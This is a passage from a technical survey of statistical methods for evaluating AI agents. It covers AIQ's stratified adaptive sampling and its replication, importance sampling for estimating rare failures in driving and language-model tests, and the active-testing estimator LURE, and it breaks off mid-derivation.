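Long programs make up more of the sample than the factor $2^{-\ell}$ might suggest, because there are far more of them than short ones. Suppose the nine instructions and the end marker are equally likely at each step. Adding an instruction makes any particular program a tenth as likely, but there are nine times as many programs of the new length, so the total share of each length falls by only 10% per symbol.

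### Filters that changed the target

Legg and Veness removed or altered some programs before adaptive sampling began. They discarded a program if it took more than 1,000 computation steps in any round, since some programs never finish and no general method can identify them all. About 90% of programs stayed within the limit and produced output every round. They also deleted pointless code such as `+-`, which adds one and then subtracts it. This made programs shorter and faster without changing what they did.

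The remaining filter checks whether a program has instructions for reading the agent's actions and for writing output. Legg and Veness say they discard programs with neither kind of instruction when they describe the language, but say they require both kinds when they describe the measured distribution.

A simplified calculation suggests that a filter can change the mix of program lengths as much as an adaptive sampler can. With ten equally likely symbols and no other filters, 69% of programs have ten instructions or fewer, not counting the end marker. Discarding programs with neither a read nor a write instruction lowers that share to 54%, and requiring both lowers it to 30%, because short programs are the most likely to lack one. Stratum weights don't reverse this change, because they are based only on the programs that passed the filter.

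This filter distorts the scores less than those figures suggest. If a program never reads the agent's actions or never writes a reward, the agent can't affect the result, and every agent's score on that program averages zero over normal and reversed rewards. Removing these programs therefore multiplies every agent's expected score by the same factor and leaves the ranking unchanged. But AIQ scores are comparable only if the tests used the same filter. In the simplified calculation, two-thirds of programs pass the looser rule and one-third pass the stricter one, so the same agent would score twice as high under the stricter rule.

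The time limit is harder to assess because it can remove environments where the agent's choices matter. Legg and Veness tried a higher limit and saw no measurable effect on their results.

The filters also let some useless environments through. The program `,%.` reads an action, overwrites it with a random symbol and outputs that symbol as the reward. It contains both required instructions, but the agent's actions cannot affect the expected reward. Vadinský lists such programs, and programs that give the agent no observation, among those that deserve further analysis.

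### The measured shift

Legg and Veness divided the legal programs into strata by length and by whether they contained particular patterns of symbols, then used Jourdain and Etoré's adaptive method to allocate runs among the strata. They report that this improved performance by a factor of roughly four, which presumably means that the sampler achieved the same precision with about a quarter of the runs.

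The AIQ paper doesn't report how much of the gain came from the strata and how much from adapting the allocation. For agent A, most of the gain came from the strata, and the same could be true of AIQ.

Legg and Veness also ran each program twice, once with normal rewards and once with reversed rewards. If an agent does unusually well with one sign, it may do badly with the other, so averaging the pair removes some of the noise. This typically improved the estimator's performance by a factor of less than 1.5, except for the random agent, where the effect was very large.

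Legg and Veness examined how the adaptive sampler had changed the mix of environments by generating 200,000 legal programs and comparing their lengths with those of the programs chosen while testing HLQ. This agent learns from experience which actions lead to reward and adjusts its own learning rate. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up almost 40% of the legal programs but only 20% of the sampler's choices. In general, the sampler chose fewer programs shorter than 20 symbols and more between 20 and 40.

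A likely reason is that HLQ reliably finds the best action in environments like `,.`, so its results there vary little.

Legg and Veness also read a variety of the generated programs and found that those with fewer than five symbols didn't produce very interesting environments, while many with about 30 symbols seemed incomprehensible. The sampler had therefore moved runs into a range where people would struggle to tell, by reading a program, whether its environment tested anything sensible. This makes faults harder to find, though it isn't evidence that the environments were bad tests.

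A longer program doesn't necessarily produce a more difficult environment. AIQ records the length of the program drawn, but a much shorter program might produce the same environment. Even an environment with high Kolmogorov complexity can seem simple to the agent. *Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) describes one that becomes complicated only after a particular sequence of $n$ actions. With two possible actions and $n = 20$, an agent acting at random has about a one-in-a-million chance of entering the complicated part. The measured shift is therefore in program length, and it is unknown how much harder the test became for HLQ.

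### What weighting restores

The shift alone doesn't invalidate the AIQ score, because Legg and Veness weighted each stratum by its target share. Programs of ten symbols or fewer made up only 20% of the sampler's choices but contributed almost 40% of the weight. On average, each short program counted about twice as much as it would have in an unweighted average, and each longer one about three-quarters as much.

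An invented example shows what would happen without the weights. If HLQ averaged 70 points on the short programs and 40 on the longer ones, its weighted score would be

$$0.4 \times 70 + 0.6 \times 40 = 52$$

and its raw score would be

$$0.2 \times 70 + 0.8 \times 40 = 46$$

The raw score would be six points lower because it would reflect a population with fewer short programs. The weights keep the simplicity prior in the score, provided that the shares are right.

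Legg and Veness say that an evaluator must know these shares in advance, but they don't explain how they obtained them. The time limit makes an exact calculation impractical, since checking whether a program passes requires running it, but an estimate from a large sample would be good enough. If the evaluator estimated the short programs' 40% share from 200,000 random legal programs, the standard error would be about 0.1 percentage points. In the invented example, an error of that size would change the overall score by about 0.03 points.

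Even with accurate shares, adaptive allocation introduces some bias, although Legg and Veness describe the stratified estimate as unbiased. They made 10,000 runs per test for most agents, so the bias was probably small unless some strata had very few runs. The risk is greater for MC-AIXI, a more advanced agent that builds a model of its environment and plans ahead, because it needed so much computation that Legg and Veness didn't give it the full 10,000 runs.

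The sampler also makes the results on short programs less precise. In a test with 10,000 runs, plain sampling would include about 4,000 programs of ten symbols or fewer, compared with about 2,000 under the distribution measured for HLQ. Halving the number of runs makes the standard error of the average on those programs about 41% larger. This is acceptable if the goal is a more precise overall score, but it is a disadvantage for an evaluator who also wants to know how well the agent handles the simplest programs.

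Legg and Veness published the fall from almost 40% to 20% for HLQ only. The sampler responds to the variance of each agent's results, so another agent could get a different mix of programs. An agent that sometimes masters simple environments and sometimes fails in them might get more short programs than HLQ did.

Legg and Veness also did not publish any scores calculated both with and without the sampler, so the argument that the test preserved the prior rests on the weighting formula.

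### Vadinský's replication

Vadinský repeated the main experiments with newly generated programs. The table shows his scores minus the original scores for three of the five episode lengths he tested. Episode length is the number of rounds in which the agent and the environment interact during one run. Freq chooses the action with the best average reward so far, and the two Q agents are simpler algorithms related to HLQ.

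| Agent | 1,000 rounds | 10,000 rounds | 100,000 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freq | −0.1 ± 0.6 | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| Q(0) | 0.0 ± 0.6 | −1.2 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| Q(λ) | −0.3 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.7 | −1.0 ± 0.7 |
| HLQ(λ) | −0.5 ± 0.6 | −0.9 ± 0.6 | −1.1 ± 0.7 |
| MC-AIXI | 3.5 ± 1.8 | −0.1 ± 1.9 | −4.3 ± 1.8 |

The four simpler agents scored within about a point of the original results, and the ranking by highest score stayed the same. At 100,000 rounds, all four scored about one point lower, which may have had a common cause, such as a slightly different sample of programs. The larger differences for MC-AIXI are hard to interpret because Legg and Veness didn't publish the exact settings they used for it.

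Vadinský (2018) concluded in his full account, *Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems*, that the test "seems to be reliable" but is sensitive to its settings. In one experiment, he varied the number of symbols available for actions and observations, using 2, 5, 10 and 20. Legg and Veness had found that larger numbers slowed learning but left the results qualitatively the same. In Vadinský's experiment, the ranking of the agents changed, and every agent except Freq scored lower as the number of symbols increased. He suggested that the agents' settings may have been too closely tuned to the five-symbol version. Changing the number of observation cells had no significant effect on the average scores.

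The agent's own settings mattered even more. Vadinský tested 840 configurations of MC-AIXI, which averaged 47.5 at 100,000 rounds. Configurations that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned further averaged 49.5. Anyone comparing two AIQ scores therefore needs to know how much effort went into tuning each agent.

The replication is weaker evidence about the sampler because none of Vadinský's three main experiments compared adaptive sampling with plain sampling. One used the default settings, one varied the action space and one varied the observation space. The replication also used the same test software, so if that software had applied the wrong stratum weights, the replication could have reproduced the error.

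A direct check would be fairly simple. The evaluator would test one agent twice, once on randomly drawn legal programs and once with the adaptive sampler, then compare the plain average from the first test with the weighted score from the second. If Vadinský's margin of ±0.6 comes from two equally precise scores, and plain sampling needs four times as many runs for the same precision, the difference between the two tests would have a margin of about one point. That would be precise enough to detect the six-point error in the invented example, but not a quarter-point bias like the one in agent A's simplified test.

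Evaluators have continued to use AIQ in modified form. Vadinský and Zeman (2024), in *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test*, compared two deep reinforcement learning methods with classical Q-learning. The methods' highest scores were similar after enough training, but their scores differed greatly after short training. Vadinský and Zeman used a patched version of the BF machine, so their scores may not be directly comparable with those from 2011.

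### The choice of reference machine

AIQ scores also depend on the reference machine, the abstract computer whose language defines which programs are short. Legg and Veness explain that a machine resembling the programming language Lisp would give more weight to environments that can be described compactly with lists, while one resembling Prolog would give more weight to environments with logical rules. An agent could therefore rank higher on one machine than on the other without any change in its abilities.

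Theory places only a loose limit on this dependence. For any two universal machines $U$ and $V$, there is a constant $c$ such that

$$|K_U(\mu) - K_V(\mu)| \le c$$

for every environment. The constant depends on the machines but not on the environment. A difference of 10 bits would be minor for an environment that takes a million bits to describe. But the weight is $2^{-K}$, so a 10-bit difference can still change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. The adaptive sampler changed the frequency of short programs by a factor of about two, and the stratum weights could correct for that. No weight calculated from the test results can settle which reference machine is the right one.

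Legg and Veness acknowledge that some reference machines cause serious problems, and they call dependence on the choice of machine perhaps the most worrying potential problem with universal intelligence. They are somewhat encouraged that BF, the first machine they tried, ranked the agents sensibly. Their results also stayed qualitatively the same after minor changes, such as reversing the order of the reward and the observation on the output tape. These checks are useful, but they all involve close variants of a single machine. Vadinský's experiment with different numbers of symbols suggests that even variants of BF can rank agents differently.

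### A test that changes complexity by design

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object to the simplicity prior itself. They point out that if each environment has a weight of $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is its complexity in bits, a one-bit environment comes up half the time, and the roughly 16 environments of four bits or less have about 95% of the weight. An agent that solves every environment below 20 bits and none above could therefore outscore one that does reasonably well at every level. They doubt that the first agent is more intelligent.

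The distribution that Legg and Veness measured is less extreme, with about 60% of legal programs longer than ten symbols. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the first is for environments classified by their shortest description in bits and the second is for filtered programs measured in symbols. Some of the long programs may also produce very simple environments.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe proposed an "anytime" test, which adjusts the complexity of the environments to the agent's level. The evaluator can stop at any point and get an approximate score, which becomes more accurate if the test continues. The test is meant to measure both weak and strong agents without giving them mostly environments that are far too easy or too hard.

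They also propose stricter rules for choosing environments. At every point in an environment, the agent must have at least two sequences of actions that lead to different total rewards within a set number of steps. The agent may make a mistake it can't undo, but its later choices must still affect its total reward. A rule of this kind would exclude `,%.`, which passes AIQ's filter.

The anytime test and AIQ's adaptive sampler can both give an agent more complex environments than the simplicity prior would, but for different reasons. In AIQ, longer programs get more runs to make the estimate more precise, and the stratum weights then restore the original balance. In the anytime test, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe want complex environments to count for more in the score itself, so reweighting the results to match Legg and Hutter's prior would undo a deliberate change.

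## Estimating rare failures by sampling risky conditions more often

In AIQ, Legg and Veness could sort programs into groups and weight each group by its share of the target distribution. This often doesn't work for rare failures, because a failure that happens once in 100,000 runs may depend on a narrow combination of conditions that no convenient group isolates. Importance sampling instead weights each run individually, so the evaluator can favour risky environments as strongly as they like, provided they know how much they favoured each one.

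With plain sampling, getting the standard error down to 10% of a small failure rate $\mu$ takes about $100/\mu$ runs, which is ten million runs for a failure that occurs once in 100,000. A test with only 100,000 runs would have a 37% chance of showing no failures.

### Weighting each run

Let $f(e)$ be the probability that the agent fails when it starts in environment $e$, allowing for whatever is random within the run. The failure rate over the target distribution is then

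$$\mu = \sum_e p(e)\,f(e)$$

The evaluator draws $n$ environments from a sampling distribution $q$, runs the agent once in each, and records $C_i = 1$ for a failure and 0 otherwise. The estimate is

$$\hat\mu = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p(e_i)}{q(e_i)}\,C_i$$

The ratio $p/q$ is the importance weight. If the sampler makes an environment ten times as likely as it is under the target distribution, a failure there counts a tenth as much. The expected value of each term is

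$$\sum_{e:\,q(e)>0} q(e)\,\frac{p(e)}{q(e)}\,f(e) = \sum_{e:\,q(e)>0} p(e)\,f(e)$$

This equals $\mu$ if $q$ is above zero wherever the agent can fail. If the sampler ignores any environments where the agent can fail, the estimate will be too low on average by exactly the failure rate they contribute. Unbiasedness guarantees very little about a single test, though, because the condition holds even if the probability of sampling such an environment is one in a trillion.

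Suppose a customer-service agent fails only when a payment times out halfway or when a customer has duplicate accounts. Each situation has a target probability of 0.001, and the agent fails in half the runs in either one, so its true failure rate is 0.001. With 1,000 runs of plain sampling, the standard error is also 0.001, as large as the failure rate. If the sampler instead divides the 1,000 runs equally between the two situations, every weight is 0.001/0.5 = 0.002 and the standard error falls to about 0.00003. Plain sampling would need roughly a million runs to match that. This is the ideal case, in which the evaluator already knows which situations cause all the failures.

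### The best sampling distribution

Because $C_i$ is either 0 or 1, its square equals itself, and the variance of the estimate is

$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_e \frac{p(e)^2 f(e)}{q(e)} - \mu^2\right)$$

Only the sum depends on $q$. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, which also gave Neyman allocation, sets its minimum:

$$\Big(\sum_e p(e)\sqrt{f(e)}\Big)^2 \le \Big(\sum_e \frac{p(e)^2 f(e)}{q(e)}\Big)\Big(\sum_e q(e)\Big)$$

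The last factor is 1, and the two sides are equal when

$$q(e) \propto p(e)\sqrt{f(e)}$$

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, derived this rule for agents whose outcomes are partly random. If the environment fully determines the outcome, $f$ is 0 or 1, so $\sqrt f = f$ and the best $q$ is proportional to $pf$. Every run then ends in failure and has a weight of $\mu$, so the estimate has no variance. Nobody can use this distribution directly, because calculating its weights requires knowing $\mu$.

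When outcomes are random, sampling in proportion to $pf$ draws too few samples from environments where the agent fails only occasionally, and the few failures seen there get very large weights. For two equally common conditions with failure probabilities of 0.64 and 0.01, the square-root rule samples the first 8 times as often as the second. Sampling in proportion to $pf$ would sample it 64 times as often, and the variance would be 2.3 times as large as under the square-root rule.

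The rule is close to Neyman's, which multiplies each group's share by $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$. For rare failures, the two are nearly the same.

### Learning from weaker versions of the agent

The evaluator doesn't know $f$, and a reliable agent produces few failures to learn it from. Uesato and colleagues therefore learned it from earlier versions of the same agent, which failed more often. They tested agents in two simulators. In one, the agent drove a car around a randomly generated track and failed if it hit a wall. In the other, it had to keep a humanoid standing, starting from a randomly chosen pose. Their method had five steps.

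1. During training, record each episode's starting condition, how far the agent's training had progressed, and whether the agent failed.
2. Train a neural network on these records to predict the failure probability $\hat f$ from the starting condition and the stage of training.
3. Draw a starting condition from the target distribution and keep it with probability $\sqrt{\hat f}$. Otherwise, discard it and draw again.
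4. Run the final agent from the condition kept, and divide the result (1 for a failure, 0 otherwise) by $\sqrt{\hat f}$.
5. Average these values, then multiply by $Z$, the average of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over many fresh draws from the target.

Step 3 is called rejection sampling. A condition is drawn with probability $p$ and kept with probability $\sqrt{\hat f}$, so the kept conditions follow the distribution $p\sqrt{\hat f}/Z$, and the importance weight is $Z/\sqrt{\hat f}$. Steps 3 and 5 may involve thousands of draws, but they only require running the predictor, which takes far less compute than running the agent.

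The predictor has to identify which conditions are riskier than others, but it can overstate every failure probability by the same factor, because that factor cancels out. Data from weaker agents can therefore be used to train it, if those agents fail in similar ways to the final one. This data mattered a great deal for the humanoid, because the median agent failed only once in 110,000 episodes after a training run of fewer than 300,000. Learning a useful predictor from the final agent alone would have taken more episodes than the whole of training.

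| Task | Simulator | Plain sampling | With predictor | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find one failure (median of five agents) | Driving | 1,000 episodes | 5 episodes | 198 times |
| Find one failure (median of five agents) | Humanoid | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% reliability | Driving | 11,000 | 750 | 15 times |
| Estimate the failure rate within a factor of three, with 95% reliability | Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

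The two tasks in the table need different samplers. To find a failure, Uesato and colleagues drew 1,000 starting conditions for driving or 10,000 for the humanoid, ran the agent in the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. With a perfect predictor, the fastest search would repeatedly run the agent in its worst environment. This helps with debugging but doesn't measure how often the agent fails in general.

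To estimate a failure rate, the sampler must reach every kind of failure often enough to measure its contribution. Uesato and colleagues argue that their estimates show good coverage, because any neglected failures would have had huge weights and greatly increased the variance. Their experiments support this because they compared repeated estimates with separate reference rates from 5 million driving episodes and 20 million humanoid episodes. An evaluator with a single test and no reference rate can't infer good coverage from low variance, because the failures with huge weights may never be sampled.

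### A missed failure mode

Suppose the predictor for the customer-service agent has learned to recognise payment time-outs but not duplicate accounts. The sampler selects time-outs with probability 0.9, duplicate accounts with probability 0.0001, and ordinary situations for the remaining runs.

| Situation | Target probability | Sampling probability | Weight | Expected failures in 1,000 runs | Contribution to the expected estimate |
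|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment time-out | 0.001 | 0.9 | 0.0011 | 450 | 0.0005 |
| Duplicate accounts | 0.001 | 0.0001 | 10 | 0.05 | 0.0005 |
| Everything else | 0.998 | 0.0999 | 10 | 0 | 0 |

The estimator is unbiased, because the contributions add up to the true rate of 0.001. But the chance that 1,000 runs include no duplicate-account failure is $(1-0.00005)^{1000}$, or about 95%. When that happens, the estimate is close to 0.0005, half the true rate. The usual formula then gives a standard error of about 0.000017 and a 95% interval of roughly 0.00047 to 0.00053, which looks precise.

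In the other 5% of tests, a single duplicate-account failure adds 10/1,000 = 0.01 to the estimate, making it about ten times too high. Averaged over all tests, the many small underestimates and the few large overestimates cancel out. The true standard error is 0.0022, which is about 130 times the standard error calculated from a typical test and more than twice that of plain sampling with the same number of runs. The evaluator would need about 60,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one duplicate-account failure.

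*Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (Arief, Huang and colleagues, 2020) proved that this kind of undetected underestimation can occur even in a simple setting. In its example, a condition $X$ follows a standard normal distribution, and the system fails if $X$ is above $\gamma$ or below $-k\gamma$. The sampler draws from a normal distribution centred on $\gamma$, so it often reaches the first failure region and almost never the second. As $\gamma$ grows and failures become rarer, the true error of a run grows exponentially relative to the failure rate. Unless the number of runs also grows exponentially, the estimate settles near the probability of the first region alone, while the error calculated from the data remains modest. With $\gamma = 3$ and $k = 1$, the two regions are equally likely under the target distribution, but the sampler reaches the second about once in a billion draws.

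They found the same problem in an experiment with two failure regions. One method they tried, the cross-entropy method, repeatedly fits a sampling distribution to the results closest to failure so far. With a single bell-shaped distribution, it found only one region and underestimated the failure rate by about 50%, even though its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. A version with two bell-shaped components performed well, but choosing two is easier when the number of regions is already known.

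Arief and colleagues address this by estimating an upper bound on the failure rate instead of the rate itself. They train a classifier to recognise failure conditions, adjust it so that it never labels a real failure as safe, and then estimate the probability of everything it labels as a failure. A poor classifier makes the bound too high but not too low. The guarantee requires that any condition more extreme than a failing one also fails, which is plausible for a car following another that brakes unpredictably. "More extreme" is much harder to define for a customer-service conversation or a software repository.

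### Mixing, clipping and normalising

A common safeguard is to draw a share $\varepsilon$ of the runs from the target distribution itself:

$$q_\varepsilon(e) = \varepsilon\,p(e) + (1-\varepsilon)\,q(e)$$

Since $q_\varepsilon$ is never smaller than $\varepsilon p$, no weight exceeds $1/\varepsilon$. The variance is therefore at most about $1/\varepsilon$ times that of plain sampling with the same number of runs. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, even a useless predictor makes the standard error at most about 3.2 times as large. The next table shows what mixing does in the missed-mode example.

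| Share drawn from the target | Weight of a duplicate-account failure | Chance of seeing none in 1,000 runs | True standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 95% | 0.0022 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 91% | 0.0016 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 76% | 0.0010 |
| 1 (plain sampling) | 1 | 61% | 0.0010 |

Mixing limits the damage from a bad predictor, but unknown failures are still hard to find. With a 10% mixture, about 100 of 1,000 runs are plain runs. If none of them reveals a new kind of failure, the evaluator can rule out, with 95% confidence, only missed failures with a combined rate above about 3%. Failures as rare as the duplicate-account ones, which have a rate of 0.05%, could go undetected.

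As a related precaution, Uesato and colleagues suggest running the plain and predictor-guided estimators side by side and using the plain estimate if it finds several failures. This requires at most twice as much testing as plain sampling. They also note that a predictor trained on weaker agents tends to overestimate risk, which makes neglecting a condition less likely. For the humanoid, they used a predictor that gave higher failure probabilities to conditions unlike any in its training data.

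**Clipping** means replacing any weight above a chosen maximum with that maximum. With a maximum of 1, a duplicate-account failure adds 0.001 to the estimate instead of 0.01. This reduces the root-mean-square error from 0.0022 to 0.0005, but it also lowers the expected estimate from 0.001 to 0.00055, and more runs would not correct that bias. Because a failure can only add to the estimate, clipping can only bias a failure rate downwards. Clipping also leaves the estimate unchanged in the 95% of tests with no duplicate-account failure, because they contain no large contribution to clip.

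**Normalising** means dividing by the sum of the weights instead of by $n$. Evaluators need to normalise when they know only the relative probabilities of the environments. Normalising introduces a bias that usually shrinks as the number of runs grows, but only if $q$ also covers the environments in which the agent succeeds. The ideal sampler from the start of the example, which divided its runs equally between the two risky situations, does not meet this condition. All its weights are equal, so the normalised estimate is the raw failure rate of 0.5, which is 500 times too high.

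With the sampler that misses duplicate accounts, normalising makes the estimate noisier. Nearly all the weight comes from about 100 runs in ordinary situations, and their number varies by about 10% from test to test. In a typical test, the normalised estimate differs from 0.0005 by about 10%, compared with 3.5% without normalising. The sum of the weights is not a useful check for the omission either, because the missing situation makes up only 0.1% of the target distribution.

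### Vehicle tests with surrogate models

Researchers who test automated vehicles have long faced these problems, since crashes are rare and the vehicle's software is usually a black box. They often build the sampling distribution from a surrogate, a simpler driving model that stands in for the vehicle. If the surrogate crashes in a traffic situation, the sampler picks that situation more often.

Yang, Bai and colleagues (2024) warn in *Adaptive Testing Environment Generation for Connected and Automated Vehicles* that a test may underestimate the crash rate if the surrogate's unsafe states don't include all of the real vehicle's. They use several surrogates to cover more unsafe states, then adjust how much each one contributes as they learn about the vehicle. In simulated overtaking, this method was more efficient than testing in ordinary traffic or in an earlier environment built on one surrogate.

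In that earlier environment, a traffic scenario consists of many successive actions by other vehicles. Changing the probabilities of all these actions would make the weight a product of many ratios. To avoid this, the environment changes the probabilities of only the few actions that matter most. The rest keep their natural probabilities, so their ratios are 1 and do not affect the weight.

Using several surrogates can waste runs on the poor ones. Control variates, which are quantities with a known average, can recover much of the loss after the test. Suppose the sampler draws from a mixture $q_\alpha = \sum_j \alpha_j q_j$, where $q_j$ comes from surrogate $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its share of the runs. For every surrogate,

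$$\mathbb{E}_{q_\alpha}\!\left[\frac{q_j}{q_\alpha} - 1\right] = \sum_e q_j(e) - 1 = 0$$

The evaluator can subtract any fixed multiple of this quantity from each weighted result without changing the expected estimate. If the quantity is correlated with the results, the right multiple removes part of the noise. *Adaptive Safety Evaluation for Connected and Automated Vehicles with Sparse Control Variates* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2022) cites a theorem that, with the best multiples, the variance is no larger than if the evaluator had used only the runs from any one surrogate. With four equally used surrogates, the estimate is therefore at least as precise as one based only on the quarter of the runs that came from the best surrogate.

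The method would need about $10^{102}$ control variates if applied directly to a ten-second scenario with ten decisions a second and ten surrogates. Yang, Sun and colleagues made it manageable by considering only the critical actions and grouping scenarios by the number of critical actions in each. In simulated overtaking, evaluation was about ten times as efficient with this method as with the earlier environment. The theorem compares the result only with the surrogates in the mixture, so it does not protect against a weakness that none of them has.

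Some of the same researchers have since applied adaptive testing to other learned agents. In *Intelligent Resilience Testing for Decision-Making Agents with Dual-Mode Surrogate Adaptation*, Yang, Xu and colleagues (2025) draw a share $\varepsilon$ of tests from the target distribution and the rest from conditions that a neural network predicts are risky. They retrain the network on the results after every 5,000 tests. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$ and up to 150,000 tests, the network's average precision, a measure of how well it ranks risky conditions above safe ones, rose from 0.119 to 0.592 in a navigation task and from 0.081 to 0.156 in a task where agents chased prey. With $\varepsilon = 0$, it reached only 0.127 in the prey task, because the tests kept returning to regions that the network already rated as risky.

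These experiments measured how well the network predicted failures, not how accurately the test estimated a failure rate. The sampler's claimed guarantee of covering all the failure states holds only as the number of tests grows without limit. As the missed-mode example shows, a sampler with such a guarantee can still miss half the failure rate in most tests of realistic size.

Updating $q$ during a test doesn't by itself bias an importance-weighted estimate, as long as the evaluator weights each run using the version of $q$ it was drawn from. Each weighted result then has an expected value of $\mu$, whatever the earlier results were. With a fixed total number of runs, the estimator therefore avoids the bias that adaptive allocation causes in stratum averages. Recalculating all the weights with the final $q$ would lose this property.

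### Rare failures of language models

For a language model, the evaluator can also fix the prompt and make unusual responses more likely. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows why a single response per prompt can be misleading. The researchers gave 313 harmful requests to Llama-3.1-8B. When the model always chose its most likely next token, it responded harmfully to 1.6% of them. When they sampled 10,000 responses per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful response.

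To estimate the probability of harmful responses with fewer samples, researchers made a less safe version of each model by adding a vector to its internal activations. They sampled from this version and weighted each harmful response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered one. This method used 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling and produced matching estimates. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful response, so it doesn't establish how accurate the method is for much rarer failures.

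Angell and colleagues also mixed the two models' probabilities at every token, which limits the weights less than mixing whole responses would. If the two models are mixed equally, the ratio for one token is at most 2, but the product over 20 tokens can reach $2^{20}$, or about a million. Choosing one of the two models at random at the start of each response, and calculating the weight from the mixture of whole-response probabilities, would limit the weight to 2.

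The estimates depend heavily on the exact prompt. Rewording one harmful question to the model Phi-4 raised the estimated probability of a harmful response from about one in a million to 19%. Even a precise estimate for one prompt is therefore a poor guide to the failure rate across users, who will phrase the same request in many ways.

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, went down to probabilities of one in a billion. They trained a copy of the model to produce the rare event more often while penalising it for moving too far from the original. Their formula for the variance separates two problems:

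$$\mathrm{Var}(\hat\mu) = \frac{\mu^2}{n}\left[\frac{1-r}{r} + \frac{\chi^2}{r}\right]$$

Here $r$ is the probability of a failure under the altered sampler, and $\chi^2$ measures how much the sampler's mix of failures differs from the true mix. The first term is large if failures are still rare, and the second is large if some kinds of failure are under-represented. In the missed-mode example, the first term is 1.2, because 45% of runs fail, but the second is about 5,000.

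They tested the method on events such as a particular word fragment appearing in a short text, because they could calculate accurate reference probabilities for these. For GPT-2 Small events with a probability below one in ten million, 128 samples typically gave an estimate within a factor of about 15 of the true probability in 95% of repeated tests. In the tests that were easiest to verify, the method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling for events this rare, even after including the computation used for training.

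The computation needed for training makes the method a poor choice for more common failures. For one sequence of words with a probability of 0.26%, it needed a twelfth as many samples as plain sampling but about 59 times as much computation overall. For another with a probability of about one in 800,000, it was 35 times as efficient overall. The tests also used texts of at most 50 tokens, whereas an agent's run can contain hundreds of thousands.

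Yang, Mittal and colleagues adjusted the training using effective sample size, which falls when a few weights dominate. They warn that this measure can stay high when the sampler has missed whole groups of failures. In the typical missed-mode test, every observed failure is a payment time-out with the same weight, so the effective sample size among failures is at its maximum.

Other approaches don't require training an altered model. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) samples responses by making a chain of small edits, accepting some and rejecting others. When Yang, Mittal and colleagues tried this on their own events, it found none with a probability below about one in 100,000. Importance sampling can also be done over prompts instead of responses, but *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that it often finds no prompts that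 trigger the rarest outputs, so its estimate is zero.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) keep the original model but change which partial responses it continues. They start with many empty responses of equal weight, extend each by some tokens, and group them by how likely they seem to end in failure. Groups that seem more likely to fail get more copies, and crowded groups that seem less likely to fail get fewer, while each group's total weight stays the same. The estimate is the total weight of the final responses that count as failures. It is unbiased however the evaluator forms the groups, but if a response that would end in a rare failure looks ordinary early on, the method may discard it before the failure happens. Applying the method to an agent would also require copying the environment midway through a run,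 which is easy for a simulator and much harder for a live web service.

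## Choosing tasks one at a time from a fixed pool

Many agent benchmarks are fixed lists of tasks. An evaluator who can do only 100 runs on SWE-bench Verified will usually want to use them on 100 different tasks out of the 500. But the importance weights used for rare failures are designed for a sampler that can draw the same environment twice. In active testing, the sampler picks one task at a time, never repeats a task, and can use all the results so far to choose the next one. The evaluator then weights the results to estimate the average over the whole list.

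Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021) developed the method for ordinary machine-learning models in *Active Testing*. The main expense in that setting was having an expert label each test input. Running the model cost little, so the sampler could use all of the model's answers to decide which ones to have checked. With agents, the main expense is usually the runs, because the benchmark already has an automatic grader. The weights work in both cases, but a sampler for agents has less information to base its choices on.

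### Correcting for choices without repetition

Let the pool contain $N$ tasks, and let $\ell_i$ be the loss on task $i$, which is 1 if the agent fails and 0 if it succeeds. The target is the average loss over the pool,

$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ell_i$$

and the agent's score is $1-R$. (If the tasks have unequal target shares $w_i$, the evaluator can replace $\ell_i$ with $Nw_i\ell_i$.) The evaluator runs only $M$ of the $N$ tasks. For now, suppose that each task has a fixed result.

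If the sampler favours tasks that the agent will probably fail, the raw average overstates the failure rate. Multiplying each result by the importance weight $1/(Nq)$, where $q$ is the probability with which the sampler picked that task, corrects this only for the first draw. Each task leaves the pool once it is drawn, so from the second draw on, the weighted result estimates only what the remaining tasks contribute to $R$. This estimate leaves out more of $R$ when the sampler is better at finding failures early.

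Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, solved the problem by adding back the losses already observed. For the $m$-th draw, they calculate

$$a_m = \frac{\ell_{i_m}}{N q_m(i_m)} + \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{m-1}\ell_{i_t}$$

The second term is the known contribution of the tasks already run, and the first term estimates the contribution of the rest. Each $a_m$ therefore has expected value $R$. Their plain average is unbiased too, but it gives early draws more weight than late ones even when the sampler chooses uniformly. Farquhar and colleagues therefore multiply each $a_m$ by

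$$c_m = \frac{N(N-M)}{(N-m)(N-m+1)}$$

before averaging. These multipliers add up to $M$. Collecting the terms for each loss gives the levelled unbiased risk estimator, or LURE:

$$\hat R_{\text{LURE}} = \frac{v_1\ell_{i_1} + v_2\ell_{i_2} + \dots + v_M\ell_{i_M}}{M}$$

The weights are

$$v_m = 1 + \frac{N-M}{N-m}\cdot\frac{1-r_m}{r_m}, \qquad r_m = (N-m+1)\,q_m(i_m)$$

and the symbols have these meanings:

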